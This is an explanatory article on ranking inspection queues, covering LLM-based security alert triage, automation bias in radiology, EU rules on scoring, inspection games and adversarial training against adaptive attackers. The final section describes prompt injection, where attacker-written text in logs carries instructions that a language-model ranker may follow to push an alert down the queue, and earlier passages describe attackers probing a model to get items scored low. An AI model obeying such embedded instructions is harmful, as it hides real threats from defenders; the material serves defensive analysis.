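The researchers in this study counted a priority as correct if it matched the severity level that the detection tool had assigned. They removed that level from the alert and didn't explain in their instructions how the tool sets it, so the models had to guess the scale. Matching that scale isn't clearly the right goal, since Ndichu and colleagues cite several surveys that find severity alone inadequate for ranking alerts.

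Training on labeled examples may remove much of the difficulty of grading risk. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained language models to assign the same four levels. They report 94.2% accuracy for grading risk and 93.7% for identifying the threat, so grading risk was no harder. The two studies used different alerts, and overall accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on rare classes such as critical alerts. Still, the contrast suggests that the models Rieger and colleagues tested struggled partly because they were given no explanation of the levels.

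Four labels are also a poor substitute for an order. GPT-4o marked 78 of the 178 alerts as high or critical, and an analyst with time for 20 would not know which of those to open. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring the order itself with *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG, over the number of alerts the team can handle in a day. With one real threat in the queue, the score is

1 / log₂(position + 1)

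if the threat falls within that number, and 0 if it doesn't. A threat in first place scores 1, in third place 0.5 and in seventh place about 0.33. With several threats, the formula adds up the values and divides by the total for the best possible order. Most prioritization studies still report measures designed for classification, partly because the public datasets lack the information needed to judge an order.

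Simpler models remain competitive at classification. A linear support vector machine, a method from the 1990s that separates two classes with a weighted sum of features (here mostly words), had the best overall F1 on the laboratory alerts. Training on other alerts from the same laboratory gave it an advantage over the language models, which got no examples, but a SOC with records of past decisions can train on its own alerts in the same way.

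Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organization sent to GPT-4 over 10 months. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were seeing and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves. According to a summary of the study by Ndichu and colleagues, the largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding, analyzing and writing commands, and another 22% were about writing and editing text. The study measured use but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the analysts' verdicts improved. It also predates the more capable agents of 2026.

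### Tests on later alerts and in live operations

How researchers divide their data can matter as much as which model they use. In a *chronological* test, the model trains on alerts up to a certain date and is tested only on later ones, as it would be in use. Many studies instead divide the alerts at random. If researchers randomly assigned 70% of the alerts from the November 2021 attack to the training data, about 748 of the 1,069 login alerts would be used for training and about 321 for testing. A model could then find the 321 by recognizing near-copies of alerts it had trained on, so the test wouldn't measure its ability to find the next attack.

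Ndichu and colleagues cite work by Pendlebury and colleagues showing that ignoring chronological order inflates reported performance. They recommend chronological tests that also track how quickly a model gets worse without retraining. In the REFINE study, a competing method called ACE caught 99.2% of threats in the earlier suspicious-process alerts and 58.0% in the later ones. Not all of that drop comes from the passage of time, because ACE had adjusted its rules to the earlier alerts.

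Little of the research comes from working security operations centers (SOCs). Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only nine used real SOC alerts or took place in live operations, and four of those nine share authors with the survey. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had only limited or simulated evidence. Only two of the 26 studies on prioritization drew on real operations, and none of the 30 on grouping alerts did.

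The benchmarks are often a poor match for the task. About two-thirds of the filtering studies use two public datasets, CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, which contain network traffic records rather than alerts. Their labels distinguish attacks from normal traffic but don't record what an analyst decided. Only one of the 87 studies tested a model in more than one environment, so there is little evidence that models that work at one organization will work at another. Very few studies tested models against attackers who adapt to them.

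Ndichu and colleagues also recommend comparing every ranker with a simple one, such as random order or the tool's severity level. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), which presents a small language model specialized in security, gives a good reason to do so. It tests the model on a queue of grouped alerts from the same family of public data as ALERT-BENCH. With a review budget of 25%, the model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups linked to an attack, while ranking by a simple count kept 42.4%. If the budget counts groups, a random order would have kept about 25%. A model from the same company with 200 times as many parameters kept 7.8%.

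## How a priority score becomes a verdict

A model that only orders the inspection queue can still end up determining the verdict. This happens when items below the cutoff pass without inspection, when inspectors follow the score instead of examining the item, or when an institution acts on the score as if it were the verdict. People may not notice this shift because the software can stay the same.

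### Passing everything below the cutoff

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on healthy women. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) analyzes "rule-out" software, which would pick out the lowest-risk mammograms so that no radiologist has to read them. A clinic could use the same score to sort its worklist. The only difference is whether, by default, a radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms later or the clinic treats them as normal.

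*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) provides data for estimating the effect of that change, because radiologists in Germany's screening program still read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. In the group read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 of 260,739 examinations as normal. A consensus group reviewed 8,032 of these and recalled 1,905 women for further tests, 20 of whom had breast cancer.

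If the program had treated the tag as the verdict, it would have missed those 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. It would also have avoided reading nearly 155,000 examinations and spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer. The number of missed cancers could be higher, since this count leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

A screening program might reasonably accept that trade. If it adopts rule-out software, it has to choose a threshold and can test it beforehand. When reviewers leave a queue unfinished, the point where they stop acts as an untested threshold that changes with their workload.

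### Inspectors who trust the score

A model's priority score may influence a person's verdict, though not a proof checker's. In April 2022 the FDA reminded health care providers that stroke-triage software is only for setting priorities. According to its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know this. The agency updated the letter in July 2023 but left its recommendations unchanged. The letter doesn't count misuses or describe an injured patient, so it is evidence that the problem worried the regulator, but not of how common it was.

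It is probably more dangerous for a provider to treat a missing flag as an all-clear than to treat a flag as a diagnosis, because a missing flag gives nobody a reason to look again. The software can't rule out a blocked artery in the brain, and some products may not check every artery. The FDA therefore stressed that a physician must still read every unflagged scan, and warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

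Radiologists in Singapore signed off quickly on X-rays that software had already rated normal. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI. For the 415 X-rays rated normal, the median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For the 28 rated critical, it fell from 3 minutes to just under 2.

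The new order alone can't explain this fall, because the AI also drafted the reports. It listed its findings, each with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologists accepted or rejected them. If the AI found nothing, the report was almost finished when the radiologist opened the image. The two sessions also used different computer systems to record the times. The researchers suggest that the AI's agreement may have lowered the radiologists' threshold for signing a normal report, which would be deference to the AI. They didn't assess accuracy, so we don't know whether 12 seconds was enough.

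The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 46.7% of the X-rays, but they added a finding that the AI hadn't flagged to only 3.1%. The software may flag too much and miss little. The radiologists may also be checking what it shows them without searching for what it leaves out, which would be worrying in a triage system.

Researchers can test for deference by giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced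 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures are probably too high an estimate of the harm. They are differences between readers given wrong advice and readers given right advice, so they include the loss of good advice. A suggested rating is also easier to copy than a place in a queue. Still, experience is not much of a safeguard, since even very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong.

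### Rare targets at the bottom of the queue

A model's scores can influence an inspector who never sees them. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it as a shift in *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a target, which increases after they have seen hundreds of harmless bags.

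Sorting makes bad items even rarer at the bottom of the queue. In the earlier example, one in 500 of the 10,000 items is bad, but among the 9,500 ranked below the top 500, only one in 2,375 is bad.

Some of the resulting caution is rational. Suppose the inspector notices a sign that is 100 times as common in bad items as in good ones. By Bayes' theorem, an item with that sign has a 77% chance of being bad if it comes from the top 500, 17% if it comes from an unsorted queue, and 4% if it comes from the bottom 9,500. But when the inspector takes an item's position into account, the verdict depends partly on the model's score. If the model mistakenly gives a bad item a low score, that can both delay its inspection and make the inspector doubt the evidence.

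A flag for one condition may also draw attention away from others. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

### Recording a verdict before seeing the score

Warning people not to rely on the software is the easiest remedy, but it may have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

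A stronger remedy is to hide the score until the inspector has recorded a verdict. The software then reveals the score, and if it conflicts with the verdict, the inspector or a colleague looks again. The organization keeps the first and final verdicts, so it can see how often the score changes people's minds and whether the changes are improvements.

The German screening program used a version of this for high scores. If a radiologist read a mammogram as unremarkable and the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations, or 0.9%, and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. The extra work is small because only these disagreements need another look. But two radiologists read each mammogram in Germany, so the second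 reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded people's answers about X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. This drop is far smaller than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because people had already committed to an answer, but the tasks and comparisons differ too much to be sure. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so recording an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct one.

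The recorded verdict also needs to include what the inspector intends to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists categorized breast images and chose the next step for the patient. Wrong risk estimates from an AI had no statistically significant effect on the categories but made the choice of next step significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, the trainees still changed the next step to follow the AI's error.

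Asking inspectors why they changed their minds may help too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A supervisor should give little weight to confidence that rises for that reason.

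Hiding the score doesn't help much if inspectors can guess it from an item's place in the queue. A tax agency that will open 500 files this month can shuffle them and mix in some that the model ranked low, but a hospital can't shuffle urgent scans without losing the benefit of prioritizing them. The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many earlier attempts to reduce it had little success.

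The evidence for hiding scores is therefore encouraging but indirect. A proper test would randomly assign inspectors to see the score before or after their first verdict, and neither the German study nor the X-ray experiment did that.

### When a credit score is a decision

An institution can treat a score as a verdict even when its procedures leave the decision to a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman identified only as OQ couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made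 the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

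The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

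The ruling doesn't ban credit scoring outright. An automated decision can be lawful if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards. These safeguards include the right to bring in a human and contest the result. The GDPR lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law may authorize.

This test depends on how clients use the score, whatever the scoring company says about its role. But agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove that people defer to the score. A bank that checks each case carefully and agrees with an accurate score 97% of the time would produce the same statistic as a bank that checks nothing. The two banks could be distinguished by their decisions in cases where the score is wrong.

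The ruling's reach beyond credit agencies is less clear. The Court's argument about missing explanations depends on one company producing the score and another using it. An agency that does both already has the information needed to explain the score. Its final decision could still fall under Article 22 if its officials merely confirm the score.

### Ranking under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. One listed use is setting priorities for emergency services, so a system that only orders a queue can be high-risk.

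Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

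The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it hard for a company selling a ranker to rely on the last condition, which is the one it would naturally choose. Under the draft, a preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. Finding the relevant legal provisions for an official would qualify, but producing a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case would not. Most suspicion scores are evaluations of that kind.

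The Commission also writes that scoring or ranking data goes beyond a narrow procedural task. For example, software for visa applications can keep the exemption if it scans documents, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It can lose the exemption if it evaluates documents to rank them, hides some, or labels some as less useful.

A company can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties the EU attaches to high-risk systems. The American rules for radiology triage, by contrast, rely heavily on a physician reading every scan. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that *profiles* people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behavior. That excludes most models that rank people by suspicion. Customs software that scores shipments from data on the goods and the businesses involved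 doesn't profile people.

The condition about past decisions is easier to meet for systems that show their output only after a human verdict. For instance, software may compare a teacher's completed grades with earlier ones to find inconsistencies and prompt a proper review, but it may not propose grades of its own.

The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Article 6(3) exemption doesn't cover those products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the two dates from August 2, 2026, and August 2, 2027.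 It still requires companies that claim the exemption to document their reasons before selling the system and to register it in an EU database.

### The case for letting the model rule

These safeguards assume that a human verdict is worth protecting, but in some tasks relying on one may make the results worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references scored 22%.

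If a physician had the last word on those hard cases, and the physician and the system erred independently, the system would be right and the physician wrong in 53% of them (0.83 × 0.64), while the reverse would happen in only 6% (0.17 × 0.36). When exactly one of them was right, it would be the physician about one time in ten. To improve the results, the physician would have to recognize those few cases and leave the system's correct answers alone.

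Human inspectors also miss rare targets, and letting a model give the verdict frees them for other work. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show abnormalities, and argues that reading mostly normal X-rays may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones. The accuracy changes in the radiography experiment imply that showing people the AI's opinion would improve their accuracy on average if the AI were right more than about a quarter of the time.

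A nominal human verdict can also hide the model's role. If a radiologist signs a normal report after 12 seconds, the hospital may record a human decision and never measure how well the software performs alone. A hospital that openly used the software's output as the verdict would have to choose an acceptable error rate and check that the software met it.

The diagnosis study's scores are weaker support for automating an inspection queue than they appear. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. 박 reports TechCrunch's objection that generalists were a weak comparison, because specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases in hospitals. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Published case reports also describe patients with something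 to diagnose, whereas most people in a screening queue are healthy. Still, these limits don't justify human verdicts in general. If a model does better than the inspectors on the same stream of items, accuracy alone is a reason to let it give the verdict.

### What a human verdict still adds

The most familiar reply is accountability, since a named inspector can explain a decision, learn from it and face consequences for carelessness. This argument is weak when the inspector has no time to disagree, because the organization then blames someone who had little control over the result. The law can also hold the organization responsible for an automated verdict, which may give the organization a better incentive to fix the system.

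People also need a way to contest a decision, and OQ couldn't challenge factors that SCHUFA wouldn't disclose. This is mainly a reason to provide explanations and human appeals, and it doesn't require a person to make every first decision. But an appeal doesn't help someone who doesn't know they need it, such as a patient whose cancer the software missed.

The argument from shared errors is stronger. Suppose human readers miss 20% of cancers at each screening, purely by chance, and a model misses 10%, always the same kind of tumor. The model does better after one screening, but if the tumors are no easier to see the second time, after two screenings the human readers have missed 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and the model still 10%. A widely used model would also miss that kind of tumor at every clinic that used it.

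Real errors lie between these extremes. Subtle tumors are hard for everyone to detect, so human readers share some errors too. A reader who follows the score also adds the model's errors to their own. The argument therefore supports human verdicts only if people reach them independently. A second model with different training might provide some of the same protection at lower cost.

Average accuracy matters less when someone is trying to get a bad item through. An attacker with access to a model can try many versions of an item until one gets a low score, then use that version against every organization that relies on the model. Human inspectors can be deceived too, but they are harder to practice on. However, they can't catch an item that the attacker has pushed below the cutoff, because they will never open it.

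## Attackers who exploit the ranking

Attackers who can predict which items will go unopened can hide among them, where even an inspector who never makes a mistake won't catch them. They don't need to see the model's scores, because they can learn enough from a team's habits. Ndichu and colleagues note that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts or skim by severity, which leaves blind spots that a capable attacker can use.

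Some attacks also score low because they look ordinary. Intruders can use a system's own legitimate commands instead of bringing in malicious software. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that triage tools ranking alerts by statistics such as event frequency often handle these attacks badly.

Retraining the model on such attacks helps until the attackers change their methods again. A more lasting remedy is to choose inspections in a way that works even if the attackers know it, which generally means making part of the choice random.

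### An inspection game with two alert types

Suppose a defender can inspect only one of two types of alert each day, and an attacker launches one attack a day through one of them. Inspecting that type always catches the attack. The defender loses 3 if an attack through type A goes undetected, or 1 if it came through type B. The table shows the defender's loss.

| | Attack through A | Attack through B |
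|---|---|---|
| Inspect A | 0 | 1 |
| Inspect B | 3 | 0 |

A ranking by possible damage would put A first every day. An attacker who notices this uses B, and the defender loses 1 a day. Always inspecting B is worse, because the attacker then uses A and the defender loses 3 a day.

Now suppose the defender inspects A with probability p. An attack through A succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it costs 3(1 − p) on average. An attack through B succeeds whenever the defender inspects A, so it costs p on average. The attacker will choose whichever is larger. Raising p lowers the first number and raises the second, so the defender does best where they are equal:

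3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

Both attacks then cause an average loss of 0.75. Any other probability gives the attacker a better option. At p = 0.6, for example, the average loss from an attack through A is 1.2, and at p = 0.9 the average loss from an attack through B is 0.9.

The attacker has a reason to randomize too. If the attacker uses A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by inspecting A and 3q by inspecting B. These losses are equal at q = 1/4. The attacker therefore uses B three days in four, even though A does three times the damage, because the defender inspects A more often. Neither side can gain by changing only its own probabilities, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no pair of fixed choices is stable in such a game, because one side would always want to switch.

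The defender has to keep only the day's draw secret, not the 3/4, so it is safest to let a random number generator choose after the day's alerts have come in.

If the attacker doesn't adapt, randomizing is worse than the best fixed choice. A defender who randomizes loses 0.75 a day on average whatever the attacker does, but a defender who always inspected A would lose nothing to someone who always attacks through A.

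Suppose the defender thinks the attacker adapts perfectly with probability r and otherwise always uses A. Always inspecting A then loses r on average, so randomizing is better only if r is above 75%. If an undetected attack through B cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 60%.

### Publishing the odds

The attacker in this example always attacks, but many people subject to inspection can choose to obey the rules. Suppose a person gains g by breaking a rule and incurs a penalty P if caught. Each inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violator is worth r. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the equilibrium. If the inspector inspects with probability y, a violator expects a net gain of g − yP, which is zero at y = g/P. If a share x of people break the rule, the inspector expects a net gain of xr − k from each inspection,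 which is zero at x = k/r.

Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the number of inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged.

An inspector can do better by publicly committing to inspect with a probability slightly above g/P, the gain from breaking the rule divided by the penalty, because breaking the rule is then no longer worthwhile. If the penalty is five times the gain, any probability above 20% is enough to deter violations. But the inspector also has to keep some inspections in reserve, because an agency that visibly uses up its budget by October can't deter anyone in November. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period while the other side keeps count. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium probabilities, the other side obeys the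 law as long as inspections remain.

Keeping the odds of an audit secret can weaken deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that people respond to the audit probability they expect, which may be lower than the true one.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply the same reasoning to benefit and loan applications, where AI could flag a limited number of cases for people to audit. They calculate how often to audit each type of claim, assuming that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. If no single claim changes the overall pattern and their other assumptions hold, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets the audit probabilities.

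*Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) points out that models of this kind usually require complete knowledge of the game, which is hard to get in a real audit. Deterrence probably works better for tax agencies than for network security, because a taxpayer who cheats faces a fine, while an intruder in another country may lose only some time. Security teams therefore have to rely mainly on catching attacks.

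### Training a policy against an attacker who adapts

A real security team handles many types of alert, and the number of false alerts changes constantly, so nobody can work out the best probabilities by hand. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns them.

The model divides time into half-hour periods. In each period, the defender sees the number of uninspected alerts of each type and divides a fixed number of inspections among the types. The attacker sees the same counts and knows the defender's policy and past inspections, but not the result of the next random draw. Because attacks take effort, the attacker also has a limited budget. If the defender inspects any alert raised by an attack, the attack fails. Otherwise, the defender suffers a loss that depends on the attack. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning the attacker gains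 exactly what the defender loses.

The defender inspects alerts of the same type at random. If an attack raises s of the N alerts of one type and the defender inspects r of them, the attack escapes with probability

C(N − s, r) / C(N, r),

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r alerts from N. In the study's intrusion data, one attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that also had about 7,200 false ones. By this formula, 20 inspections would catch it about 96% of the time. Another attack raised 24 alerts among about 4,000 false ones, and the defender would need nearly 500 inspections for the same chance. A good policy can therefore cover noisy attacks cheaply and spend most of its inspections on quiet ones.

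There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues used the *double-oracle* method, which starts with a few and adds more as needed:

1. Give each side a simple policy, such as spreading its budget evenly.
2. Calculate the defender's loss for every pair of policies found so far, and solve this small game for the probabilities with which each side should use its policies.
3. Train a new attacker policy to do as much damage as possible against the defender's current mix of policies, and a new defender policy to lose as little as possible against the attacker's current mix.
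4. If either new policy improves on the current mix, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the game with two alert types, the method could start with a defender who always inspects A and an attacker who always uses A. The attacker's best response is to switch to B, and the defender's best response to that is to inspect B. Solving the game with these four policies then gives the 3/4 and the 1/4.

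The training in step 3 uses reinforcement learning. For the defender, a neural network called the *actor* takes the alert counts and outputs the share of the inspection budget for each alert type. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the long-run loss from that allocation, and training adjusts the actor toward allocations with lower estimated losses. The attacker has its own pair of networks.

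The loop usually ended within 15 rounds. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) explain that the double-oracle method reaches an equilibrium when the best responses are exact. Trained networks give only approximate best responses, so the final policy is robust against the attackers found during training, but a better attacker may exist.

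### Results for intrusion and fraud

For the intrusion test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded network traffic that included seven kinds of attack. The harmless traffic came from only ten computers, so they multiplied its alerts by 100, to about 92,000 per half hour. The defender could inspect 500 to 1,500 of them.

Against an attacker who adapted, the learned policy did about 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over the alert types, which itself did much better than following Suricata's fixed priorities. The fixed priorities probably did worse because ordinary activity raised about 48,000 top-priority alerts every half hour, while four of the seven attacks raised none. A defender who worked down the list would never have reached an alert from those four.

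The learned policy didn't need an exact estimate of the attacker's budget. When the defender prepared for an attacker with 120 minutes of effort per period but faced one with 60 or 180, the loss was only about 5% higher than with a correct estimate. The policy also beat the alternatives against attackers who didn't adapt and either spread their effort evenly or went for the most damaging attacks.

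The second test used 284,807 credit card transactions, of which fewer than 0.2% were fraudulent. Three alert types produced about 96 false alerts per half hour, and the defender could inspect 10 to 30 alerts. The learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, and misjudging the attacker's budget reduced its performance by less than 10%. The alternatives included two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO, which plan before seeing the alerts and consider only one period at a time. In some cases they did worse than spreading inspections evenly.

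But RIO did better than the learned policy against a greedy attacker, who picked the frauds with the highest expected gain. Its advantage was 8% with 10 inspections and 13% with 30. A defender who is sure of facing such an attacker should prefer RIO. With 30 inspections, however, an attacker who adapted could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse, while the learned policy still performed well.

These results come from simulations that favor the defender in some ways. Tong and colleagues left out attacks that raise no alerts. They also assumed that inspecting a single alert from an attack exposes it, though Tsegai and colleagues found that a language model often dismissed attack alerts it had investigated. The defender also has to know which attacks are possible, how many alerts each one raises, and how much of the attacker's budget each one uses. Tong and colleagues tested only errors in the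 defender's estimate of the total budget.

### Later work on adaptive attackers

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) kept the same game but used a learning method that also rewards a policy for varying its choices. Its defender lost up to 30% less than one trained with the 2019 method. The new method helped most when inspections were scarce. In the intrusion test with a known attacker budget, the improvement fell from 21% with 500 inspections to under 5% with 1,500. If each defender faced an attacker trained by its own method, part of the improvement could come from *SAC-AP*'s attacker being weaker.

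Other researchers have moved from choosing alerts to defending whole networks. *CyGym* (2025) uses the double-oracle loop in simulated networks where the attacker and defender both act on individual devices. Lanier and Vorobeychik made this practical for networks of 20,000 devices by training a scorer that picks a few devices for the main policy to consider. Their method therefore includes a learned ranking, and the policy can't act on a device the scorer wrongly leaves out.

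*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models a defender who steps in at random times. While the defender is inactive, the intruder advances toward an important machine.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses the need to know the possible attacks in advance. It trains attackers to use new capabilities, then retrains the defender against them. The retrained defender made these attackers less successful and still did well against the original ones, but someone still has to describe the new capabilities before training can begin.

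Assuming a very capable attacker can also make a defense worse. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, point out that real intruders don't know, for example, how likely each action is to raise an alert. In their simulations of ransomware attacks, defenders who prepared for the worst case learned worse policies. Tong and colleagues argue that a less informed attacker can only do less damage to their defender. Both findings can hold, because that argument applies to a given policy, and a different policy might do better still against the weaker attacker. Training against an attacker who learns is still worthwhile, because Galinkin and colleagues found that the resulting defenders also did well against scripted attackers they had never faced.

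There is little evidence that working security teams use these methods. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of alert filters in production seldom report common protections against evasion.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also use up the available inspections by triggering many worthless alerts. In *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), Shah, Sinha and colleagues tested this attack on a system that US defense agencies were considering.

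In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, a security center receives about 1,919 alerts an hour, and its regular analysts can handle 1,920. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides each hour how many extra analysts to call in. The extra analysts can make 28,800 additional inspections over two weeks, and the center wants to deal with alerts within four hours on average. The system's designers had trained the policy only against random surges. Shah and colleagues trained an attacker that could see the backlog and how many additional inspections were left, and could choose when to send extra alerts.

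In 500 simulated runs, an attacker with 28,800 extra alerts never pushed the average time above two hours with a daily limit, or above three hours without one. But an attacker with 10% more alerts pushed it above four hours in 22% of all hours, even with a daily limit. The regular analysts are already busy, so nearly every extra alert uses up an extra inspection, and the outcome depends on whether the attacker's extra alerts outnumber the defender's extra inspections.

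Shah and colleagues also proved that, when regular capacity is fixed and budgets are equal, a simple rule is likely to keep the backlog under control. Whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen level, the center adds one inspection for each alert above that level. In the tests, waits under this rule rose above three hours but stayed within the four-hour limit. The trained policy did better, but a manager can understand and check the rule more easily.

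The trained policy also had a weakness that its designers missed because they assumed extra alerts would arrive in batches the same size as the blocks in which the center assigns analysts. An attacker who used batches of other sizes could provoke a larger response than the alerts required, exhaust the reserve and push the time above four hours in 12% of hours. After the researchers retrained the policy on these attacks, it waited longer before calling in help and kept the time within two hours in 95% of hours. Further searches found no other harmful attack.

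Teams can rarely review every alert in a flood individually. In *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025), one simple test flood against four sensors produced over 103,000 alerts, more than three times the army system's two-week reserve. Filtering the alerts by source showed they all came from one address, so a team could handle them as a single incident. Grouping helps less when the extra alerts have no obvious feature in common.

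Flooding does more harm when inspection stops at a cutoff. Shah and colleagues measured delays, but a team that reads only the top 500 alerts a day never sees the alerts that a flood pushes below that point. If 400 of the 500 are worthless, only 100 remain for everything else. The team can limit the damage by capping inspections for each source or alert type. Tong and colleagues' policy sets a maximum share of the budget for each type. A flood of one type then can't use up the inspections for the others, though it still makes a real attack of that type harder to find.

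### Text that attackers write

A language model that ranks alerts often reads text that an attacker wrote. For example, security logs record requested web addresses and attempted usernames, both of which outsiders choose. If such text contains instructions, the model may follow them instead of treating them as evidence. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can push an alert down the queue even if the inspector makes no mistakes.

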